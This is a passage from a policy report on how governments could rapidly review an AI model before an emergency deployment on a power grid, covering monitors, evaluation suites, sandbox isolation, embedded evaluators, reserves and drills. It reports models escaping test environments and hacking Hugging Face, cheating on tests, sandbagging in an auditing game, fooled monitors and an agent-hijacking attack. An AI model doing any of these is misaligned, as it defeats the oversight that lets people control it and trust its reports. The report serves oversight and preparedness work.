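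The monitor also has to be strong enough for the model it watches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for February describes work in which one model looked for signs that another was secretly pursuing a second task, and its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two. If the new model in an emergency review is stronger than any the reviewers have, their monitor will probably perform worse than it did in practice runs.

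METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a tougher test of monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same. The test still gives reviewers a reason to attack their own checker before they rely on it. METR has also published MALT, a dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations (*Featured Research*). Reviewers could use it to measure how much a checker misses and how often it flags honest work.

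Interpreting the results is harder to automate. METR found that AI agents were strongest where progress is easy to verify, and significantly weaker where a task needed strategic judgement or an understanding of how an adversary thinks. A reviewer needs both to decide whether an odd repair is a mistake, a clever fix or an attempt to hide something. If reading takes three of the five days of analysis and automation cuts it to half a day, the review falls from 11 days to eight and a half, with people still needed for the two days of interpretation.

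### A model that reviews its relatives

An automated reviewer may share the flaw it is supposed to find if it is a copy of the new model or an earlier model from the same company. Such a model is often the obvious choice because it is available and strong, and the company's engineers know how to run it.

In an experiment summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues tested *activation oracles*, models trained to report on what is happening inside another model. They built one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting the fixation of the model it came from. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word.

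The flaws in the research model were small and artificial, and an oracle reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers, so the result may not carry over to a reviewer that reads test records. Still, it is a reason not to rely on version 4 alone to review version 5, particularly if both were trained on the same data.

Using a model from another company reduces this risk but may mean accepting a weaker reviewer. It also doesn't guarantee independence, since companies train on much of the same public text and may use similar methods. The grid reviewers could run version 4 and an outside model separately, and have people read every run on which the two disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both models may make the same mistake. Before an emergency, the grid reviewers could plant known flaws in test models and record which flaws version 4 and the outside model each miss.

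### How quickly a suite goes out of date

The time spent on a suite is wasted if new models can complete most of its tasks before the emergency comes. METR was already building longer tasks in late 2025 because leading models could complete many of its existing ones, according to its *Progress Report* (2025) for November. On 29 January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR acknowledged at once that the latest models could already complete most of the expanded suite.

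On 8 May, 14 weeks later, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's estimate for the model was "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, Metavert reports.

How far ahead must a suite reach? If the time horizon doubles every d days, then over D days it grows by a factor of

2^(D/d)

METR's January figures gave a doubling time for task horizons of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. To last a year, a suite would therefore have to measure horizons about 7 to 17 times longer than today's. If the best model can now do ten-hour tasks, the suite would need tasks that take an expert 70 to 170 hours, or roughly two to four working weeks. These multiples are approximate because METR corrected an error in its method in March.

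Tasks of that length are slow to make. Measuring how long an expert needs requires paying several experts to spend weeks on each one. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

Replacing tasks also changes the measurement scale. When METR moved to the new suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. After each revision, reviewers would have to rerun the comparison models and reset the pass marks. Otherwise, the old pass marks could let through models they were meant to stop.

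METR's newest coding suite, MirrorCode, which it built with the research group Epoch AI, covers much longer work. A model must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. But the early results, which METR published in April 2026, already included successes on tasks that would take a human weeks, such as reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. MirrorCode also measures work whose progress is easy to check, so it can't fill the gap in tests of judgement, stealth or skill against an adversary.

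Evaluation suites may now be going out of date even faster. On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, based on internal data and about 15 interviews. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi, who quotes the report. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

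METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with great uncertainty. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, about two, an evaluation suite built to last a year at the old pace would last about six months. It would last nine months at 1.3 times the old pace and four months at three times.

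There are reasons to doubt the size of the change. METR said the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

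The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study included several models Anthropic had not released, with training runs that ended between July and October. Reviewers who build tests around publicly available models may therefore already be a generation behind the model they will have to review.

Testing a company's strongest internal models every few months would narrow that gap. METR thinks this is more promising than reviewing each model at release, at least for the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Regular testing would show when a suite had become too easy, and the emergency model would more often be closely related to one the reviewers had recently tested.

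METR has already used an earlier review in this way. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create certain serious risks. When OpenAI presented GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR could therefore focus on whether the model was another small improvement. It found no important change in design or training incentives, and a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This method resembles the advance review of pandemic flu vaccines. The faster models improve, the sooner the earlier conclusion stops being valid.

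### Checking the test environment

A test can itself do harm if the isolated environment has a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several companies' models also reached real outside systems during misconfigured evaluations that year.

Such a mistake could be worse in the grid review, where the model's task is to find weaknesses in power equipment and act on them. If someone left the simulated substation connected to the operator's network, the model could damage real equipment during an attack, and it might have no way to tell that the equipment was real.

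GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that a capable model will often find flaws in its test software without being asked. A newer model may therefore exploit a gap that its predecessor never used. People who did not build the test environment should try to reach a harmless outside target from within it, and confirm that the attempt fails and sets off an alarm. They should also check that no task refers to a real organisation's systems, and rehearse shutting everything down.

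A single late change can undo the isolation, so one check isn't enough. The prepared team will be making late changes throughout the day it spends adapting its tests to the attack, when its members are tired and in a hurry. The timetable should reserve part of that day for repeating the check, even if this delays the first test by several hours.

Tight isolation can also distort the results. On the real grid, the model might look up equipment manuals online or ask an engineer about an old repair. Without that help it may perform worse in the test, so reviewers could underestimate both its usefulness and its danger. They can copy the manuals and repair records into the test environment, but this could take weeks for hundreds of substations with equipment of different ages, so they would need to do it before an attack.

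## Standing review teams and reserves

The people who run the tests also need to be in place before an attack. A *standing review team* is a group of reviewers who already have jobs, security clearances and access to AI models when the emergency begins. Building such a team from nothing takes longer than most emergencies allow, and the grid operator has only a week. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. The full report, written with colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that hiring takes three to six months even by the government's faster routes. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take from six months to more than a year.

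Reviewers also need time with a system before they can attack it well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. Reviewers who had first seen the system that week might have dismissed the flaws. OpenAI chose this example to show its partnership in a good light, although doing so meant publicising a weakness in its own product.

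A government could keep reviewers ready in its own institute, place them inside AI companies, or keep a list of outside experts to call up.

### Government institutes

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has agreements with five AI companies. It also leads an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which lets it draw on specialists elsewhere in government. The grid review needs this mix of skills because someone who can test an AI model may not know which repairs would trip a breaker.

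The centre's position is weak, though. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing, so an administration could shrink or close it without a change in the law. It also has little money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to the same column, and many took a pay cut to join from AI companies and universities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Like CAISI, it depends on voluntary agreements, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own. If the grid under attack were British,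 the institute could have its reviewers and simulated substation ready but no model to test.

### When two governments test in turn

Something close to this happened in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. But the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, in a letter cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s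 new AI models*.

American officials said they wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible precaution with a model that can break into computers, but if the British team starts testing only after the American team finishes, a British minister who wants both results has to wait for the two reviews combined. If the teams work at the same time, the minister waits only for the slower one.

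Whether two teams review a system at the same time or one after the other can decide whether a waiver looks worthwhile. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost $50 million, and an 11-day review that found 60% of serious defects was just worth running. If two teams each carry out such a review and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 16% of the defects (0.4 × 0.4) and save $840 million on average. Working at the same time, they cause $550 million in delay costs. If the second team waits for the first, the delay costs $1.1 billion, and the minister would do better to waive both reviews than to run them in sequence. Real teams would probably miss some of the same defects, which makes waiting for the second even harder to justify.

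The British team could adapt its tests while it waits, but that step took only one of the 11 days in the earlier timetable. It would save more time by basing its own decision on the American results. The Americans would then have to share everything, including how they scored the doubtful runs, and the British would have to trust tests they did not run.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that no outcome is certain to be permanent "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The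 reported request stood for a little over two weeks, long enough to contain the whole grid emergency.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Outside testers have usually had much less access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it reached the model through an online connection and signed a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

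OpenAI tried a closer arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked this claim.

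The two researchers gave OpenAI their findings in a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators had no independent right to say what it had removed. For an emergency review, who received the full report matters more than the ten-week delay, because an official deciding whether to connect a model to a power grid would need the detail that only OpenAI received.

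In September Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access in October. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post as saying that the agreements also support the company's commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between the US government and AI companies.

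Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The table compares these two agreements with the summer pilot.

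| Evaluator | Size and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | 2 people, 3 weeks | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Broad summary; no independent right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research | 6 people, 4 months | Agreed models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; may explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | One report, on released models only; may say if restrictions affected it |

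METR's new agreement covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

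Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Goodfire reportedly declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

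### The case against the November agreements

Critics say that OpenAI has not given the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the outside teams and choose which employees the teams speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

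Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, though it agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. An outsider would have trouble telling these motives apart, because a company that wants to hide something can usually find a security reason for doing so.

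Some of the critics have disputes with OpenAI. The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing it, and the company had recently fired three of the safety researchers who object most strongly. But Transluce itself supports their main point, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

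thezvi welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This gap matters in an emergency, when a company is most tempted to depart from its usual practice. Transluce plans to look in 2027 at how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model, which would cover part of it.

These agreements have some advantages for the grid. The evaluators will already know OpenAI's tools and many of its models, and will already have passed its screening. But the operator wants an unreleased model, and Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms don't mention sharing them with a government. Transluce's published terms also don't let it stop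 a release.

### Who has agreed to hurry

None of these arrangements has an emergency timetable, as far as their published terms show. Executive Order 14409 does not shorten its usual 30-day limit for a crisis. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but not emergencies. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the board committee. This process may work well over six weeks, but a single disagreement could use up all the time in a four-day review.

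Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, says outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. Altman had already promised the access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Whoever was right, such bargaining takes time the grid operator does not have.

An emergency clause could settle most of the terms of review beforehand. For example, the company might agree to give named reviewers access to the new model within two hours of a request, and to approve or refuse any further request within two hours. If the company refused, the reviewers would record the refusal and continue, and the official making the decision would see the record. The clause would also have to let reviewers send that official their full findings, under whatever secrecy the findings require. In an ordinary year, the company's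 lawyers would have weeks to negotiate the clause.

### A reserve of outside experts

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a government can keep everyone it needs on staff. Employing hundreds of specialists at close to private-sector salaries would cost too much, and federal pay limits probably rule it out. The specialists would also fall behind if they stopped working on the newest models. O'Brien and colleagues instead propose a national AI reserve corps, a pool of experts from companies, universities and non-profits who have already passed security checks. The government would call them up for short periods, pay them, protect their regular jobs as it does for military reservists, and train them together between crises.

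They also suggest "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts receive a retainer and start work as soon as the government calls. Agencies could add crisis clauses to existing contracts, or set up larger framework contracts with several firms whose staff hold clearances. Agencies can place orders quickly under a framework contract, but setting one up takes a long time, so it needs to be in place before an attack.

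In most of the report's seven crises, AI itself causes the damage or helps an attacker. The people it proposes mobilising include model evaluators and specialists in attacking AI systems, so a reserve could also help with a review. The legal obstacles would be much the same, and some would be worse.

One American law lets agencies borrow staff from outside and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes for-profit companies and therefore the leading AI developers. Agencies can appoint people from those companies as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. This could be a serious problem for CAISI, because its regular employees test AI models and the extra reviewers would be needed for the same work. A third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but no sharing of salary costs, so a reservist could lose a lot of income.

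Clearance rules also exclude some experts. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens, and many of the clearances a crisis would require are open only to citizens. Past drug use may disqualify others or discourage them from applying. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners recommend faster clearance routes and more use of interim clearances, but an interim clearance won't help a reviewer who is ineligible.

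Conflicts of interest are harder to solve for a review than for most emergency work. Someone tracing an intruder through a network can usually do the job honestly while owning shares in an AI company. But a reviewer with shares in the company that built the model gains if the model passes, and one with shares in a rival gains if it fails. Employees of AI companies often own shares or options in them. Few people would sell their shares for a week's work, and restrictions on their later jobs could outlast the emergency by years. The reserve could recruit mainly from universities and non-profits, where fewer people own such shares, but it would then miss many of the people with the most recent experience.

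Developers might also refuse to let a rival's employees study an unreleased model. They already worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters (via CNA). And a company may be unwilling to lend its best people during a crisis, when it needs them itself.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how an urgent review works without a reserve. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. A larger team might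 have read more of the records itself, but without a reserve, some of the six days would have gone to screening the additional people, giving them devices and explaining the company's systems.

### Why reviewers need spare time

A standing team can be fully staffed and still unable to help because it is busy with other reviews. Engineers who study queues have a simple formula for this. Suppose a team can complete μ reviews a month on average, λ new ones arrive each month at random, and the team takes them one at a time in order of arrival. If the length of the reviews also varies at random in a certain standard way, the mean time from a model's arrival to the verdict is

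1 / (μ − λ)

For a team that can do four reviews a month, this gives the following times.

| Reviews arriving each month | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | half a month |
| 3 | 75% | 1 month |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months |

The review itself takes about a week in every row, and the rest of the time is waiting. Going from two arrivals a month to 3.6 raises the workload by 80% but makes the total time five times as long. The team can't save free hours from a quiet week for a busy one, so the busier it is, the longer each backlog lasts. A new model gets a verdict in two weeks because reviewers are idle half the time, though a manager who sees those idle hours may think the team is too big.

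If the reviewers drop their other work to review the grid model, it doesn't have to wait, however busy they were, but the ordinary reviews pile up. Suppose the emergency takes the team 11 days. If the team is normally busy 90% of the time, almost ten days of other work arrives in that period. The team has only a tenth of its time free to catch up, so clearing the extra backlog takes about 99 days, compared with 11 days for a team that is normally busy half the time. During the 99 days, other companies would wait longer for their results, and some might ask for waivers too.

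Emergencies also tend to break the formula's assumption that models arrive independently. If attackers are bringing down the grid, several companies may offer models at once. The operator may want one model for repairs and another for tracing the attack, but a single review team can put only one of them first.

The formula also shows that a shared team can be faster than separate ones. Two companies might each have an embedded team that can do four reviews a month and receives three, so each model takes a month. If the teams merged and could finish each review in half the time, they would do eight a month and receive six, and each model would take half a month. In practice, they would gain less because some steps, such as interpreting a strange result, don't go twice as fast with twice the people. Even so, one company's embedded reviewers may be idle while another's have a queue, and the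 terms of the idle reviewers' access probably stop them from helping.

A reserve could shorten the queue without a permanent increase in staff. If reservists raised the first team's capacity from four reviews a month to six, while 3.6 a month still arrived, the mean time would eventually fall from 2.5 months to less than two weeks. This depends on the reservists being able to do useful work from the start. Newcomers who need a week of explanations from the regular reviewers would make the queue longer at first, which is the main reason the joint training that O'Brien and colleagues propose would be worth paying for.

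### Who would pay for the slack

The spare time is cheap compared with a delay in a serious emergency. Suppose a team of 20 reviewers costs $400,000 per person a year, including overheads, or $8 million in all. If they are busy half the time, their spare time costs $4 million a year. If each day of delay costs $50 million, as before, the spare time pays for itself in any year when it prevents about two hours of delay. If such an emergency came only once in 20 years, the spare time would cost $80 million over that period and would still be worth it if it prevented two days of delay. These figures are invented, and the real cost would include computing power and test equipment. Even this small team would use up most of the annual budget that Mint reports for CAISI.

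Between reviews, the team could update its tests, compare short reviews with full ones and study each company's newest models. This work leaves the team available for an urgent review as long as they can drop it within an hour. If a manager commits them to fixed deadlines for other agencies, the team loses that spare capacity, even though it still appears to be available.

Taxpayers are the natural source of money, since the public bears most of the harm if a review fails. But a review team that had not yet handled an emergency would be as easy to cut as pandemic vaccine research. Charities can help for a time, and organisations like Transluce that decline payment from the companies they assess need other funding. Donors seem unlikely to pay indefinitely for reviewers to be kept available for emergencies.

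AI companies could pay too. They argued hard over how long the US government should have to review their models, so they evidently value a quick answer. If each company hired its own reviewers, it could replace those who refused approval too often. A compulsory levy paid into a government-controlled fund would avoid this. Grid operators and others who might need an emergency review could also contribute, much as they pay for insurance.

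The levy should be a yearly charge for keeping the team ready. If companies paid per review, the team would earn the most when it had no time to spare, so its managers would have a reason to keep it fully booked.

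## Drills for reviewers and decision-makers

A review team with staff, tests and money can still fail in its first emergency because it has never done an emergency review. A *drill* is a timed rehearsal of a review and the decision that follows it. Governments have held similar pandemic exercises for years, and Britain's experience before COVID-19 suggests that acting on the lessons is harder than finding them.

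### Three kinds of exercise

In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through what they would do. For the grid, the minister, the operator, the reviewers and the AI company's lawyers might spend an afternoon on it and discover that two officials each think the other has the power to refuse the model. A tabletop exposes gaps like this well and is easy enough to repeat every few months. But it can't show how long anything takes, because a lawyer can say "you'd have access by Monday" without having to provide it.

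In a *timed run*, people carry out the whole procedure while someone records when each step ends. The lawyers grant access, and the reviewers connect a model to the simulated substation. The run measures T, the length of the review in the waiver formula, but not q, the chance that the review finds a serious defect. If the reviewers pass the model, nobody knows whether they missed a defect or there was none.

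In a *blind test*, the organisers measure q by planting defects, called *seeded faults*, in some of the test models without telling the reviewers which ones. The organisers know the right answers, so they can count both misses (faulty models that pass) and false alarms (sound models that fail). The result covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which was close to a timed run. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, they worked from their usual offices where possible, communicated by email and telephone, and met in real time. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's emergency committee. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 additional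 deaths.

The agency concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 lessons. Some national plans named organisations that no longer existed. Some participants had no plan, and others had written one in the months before the exercise but had not yet trained anyone to use it.

Cygnus also made the system look better staffed than it was. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that plan for emergencies in each area, took part. Public Health England's emergency managers could advise all eight, but one evaluator pointed out that they could not have given every forum that much help in a real pandemic. An AI review team that sets aside its other work for a drill would overstate its capacity in the same way.

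The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) notes that participants therefore had no chance to practise stopping it. Before COVID-19, no exercise in any of the four UK nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. A release-gate drill that began with the model already on the reviewers' machines would similarly leave out the negotiation over access.

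The government set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic flu. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had found this reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The body representing local councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through someone else's legal proceedings. The inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

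The Cygnus report, dated July 2017, proposed a "Pandemic Concept of Operations", a single description of who does what. That proposal did eventually lead to a similar new document, which the Cabinet Office developed under the same name in 2025, according to the UK government (2026).

The report recommended considering legal "easements", meaning rules that the government could relax in a severe pandemic, and participants began listing what such a law would need. Relaxing some of those rules may well have been justified. But a release-gate drill that runs late could just as easily lead to a recommendation for a quicker waiver, since that takes less work than fixing the review. The organisers should therefore have to identify which step caused the delay before anyone proposes dropping the check.

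### Pegasus and Polaris

A much larger British exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. A minister told the House of Lords that 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the core of the exercise took place on three days between 18 September and 30 October (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the scenario was deliberately unlike earlier pandemics, so that planners would not just prepare for a repeat of the last one.

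Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, objected that three separate days with long breaks could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister replied that exercises are partly about making sure the right people and processes are in place and that people know each other. Both points seem right. Reviewers who have met the company's engineers will work faster with them, but a drill held only during office hours won't show what they overlook on the third night of an emergency.

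The government's early findings from Pegasus include a need for clearer decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance, particularly for local bodies. A tabletop exercise, Solaris, had already pointed to part of this. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that feedback from seventeen local forums after Solaris mentioned inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Since an afternoon's discussion can reveal problems like these, it makes sense to hold one first and fix what it reveals, so that the expensive exercise can be used to find other problems.

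Learning from Pegasus has been slow. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six, an action plan stating who will do what (*Inquiry Recommendations*). Live participation in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), but the full report is not due until winter 2026, about a year later, according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The government can fairly say that the exercise was unfinished, because it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. It also used early findings in its new strategy, but local forums have had to wait for the details. One peer told the Lords that forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

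The World Health Organization's exercises have tested whether countries can share emergency staff. In the first, Polaris, more than 15 countries spent two days in April 2025 responding to a fictional virus (WHO, 2025). Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, called the exercise a strong signal that "we are collectively more ready than we were" (WHO news release, 2025). He was an organiser assessing his own exercise, and his opinion would carry more weight with a figure for how quickly staff could have reached a country that asked for them.

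Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026 and used a fictional bacterium. allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026) reports that 26 countries and territories and 600 experts took part. This time, according to WHO, participants practised matching each country's needs with the staff that partner organisations could offer. The results will go into a report with recommendations for each country and region, according to *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

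### A blind test of AI reviewers

None of these exercises could show how often experts would miss a hidden problem. AI researchers can measure this with an *auditing game*, in which one team prepares some faulty models and another tries to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the UK's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI, a research organisation. The fault was *sandbagging*, which here meant that a model did worse on certain tests than it could have. This is a serious problem for a safety review because it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

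A team of three or four reviewers received five models, two faulty and three sound, without knowing how they were trained. An earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues inspired the design, but Taylor and colleagues let the opposing team add sound models to catch reviewers who suspect everything. Some of the sound models had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

The conditions were close to those of a prepared review. The reviewers developed most of their methods beforehand, and their time limit began when they received the models. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, or about a week for a team of four. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models.

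They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the faulty models and flagging all three sound ones. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the faulty model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. An official would have got three right by passing every model without testing, or two by refusing every model.

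A single game with five models is weak evidence about reviewers in general. Missing one of two faulty models is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The opposing team was also trying hard to fool the reviewers, and accidental faults may be easier to find. The reviewers did better in an easier practice game, though they again missed one faulty model. The result is a good reason not to assume that skilled people with prepared tests will find what they are looking for, but it doesn't prove that a week is too short.

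The game also gave reviewers a technique they could use next time, which is to train the model on a single correct example from the test. This brought out the full ability of every faulty model, but it sometimes improved the sound ones too, so it was better at removing the fault than at detecting it. Reviewers with four days may not need to know whether the grid model is hiding an ability if they can bring the ability out and test it. To do that, they need the company to let them train a copy of the model, which many access agreements might not allow. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its ability for its own reasons could be harder to restore than one trained to underperform.

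### Choosing the emergency

A team that always rehearses an attack on a power grid will mostly learn how to respond to that kind of attack. To avoid such narrow preparation, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government collect very different scenarios and ask what it would need to be able to do in each, rather than guess which crisis is most likely.

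The planners choose scenarios by first declaring a few yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks involving AI, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. These three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. Choosing the questions still introduces bias, but others can see and criticise it. The planners cite an American planning set from the 2000s in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

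Their scenarios are crises that AI causes or worsens, so drills for a release gate need different questions. Three useful ones would be:

- Is the emergency an attack, or an accident or natural event?
- Is the model an update of one that reviewers already know, or a new one?
- Will it carry out actions itself, or only advise people?

The grid model is an update that installs repairs during an attack. A case that differs in all three respects might be a new model that advises hospitals during an epidemic, and the simulated substation would be no use for that drill. At four drills a year, the team would cover all eight combinations in two years.

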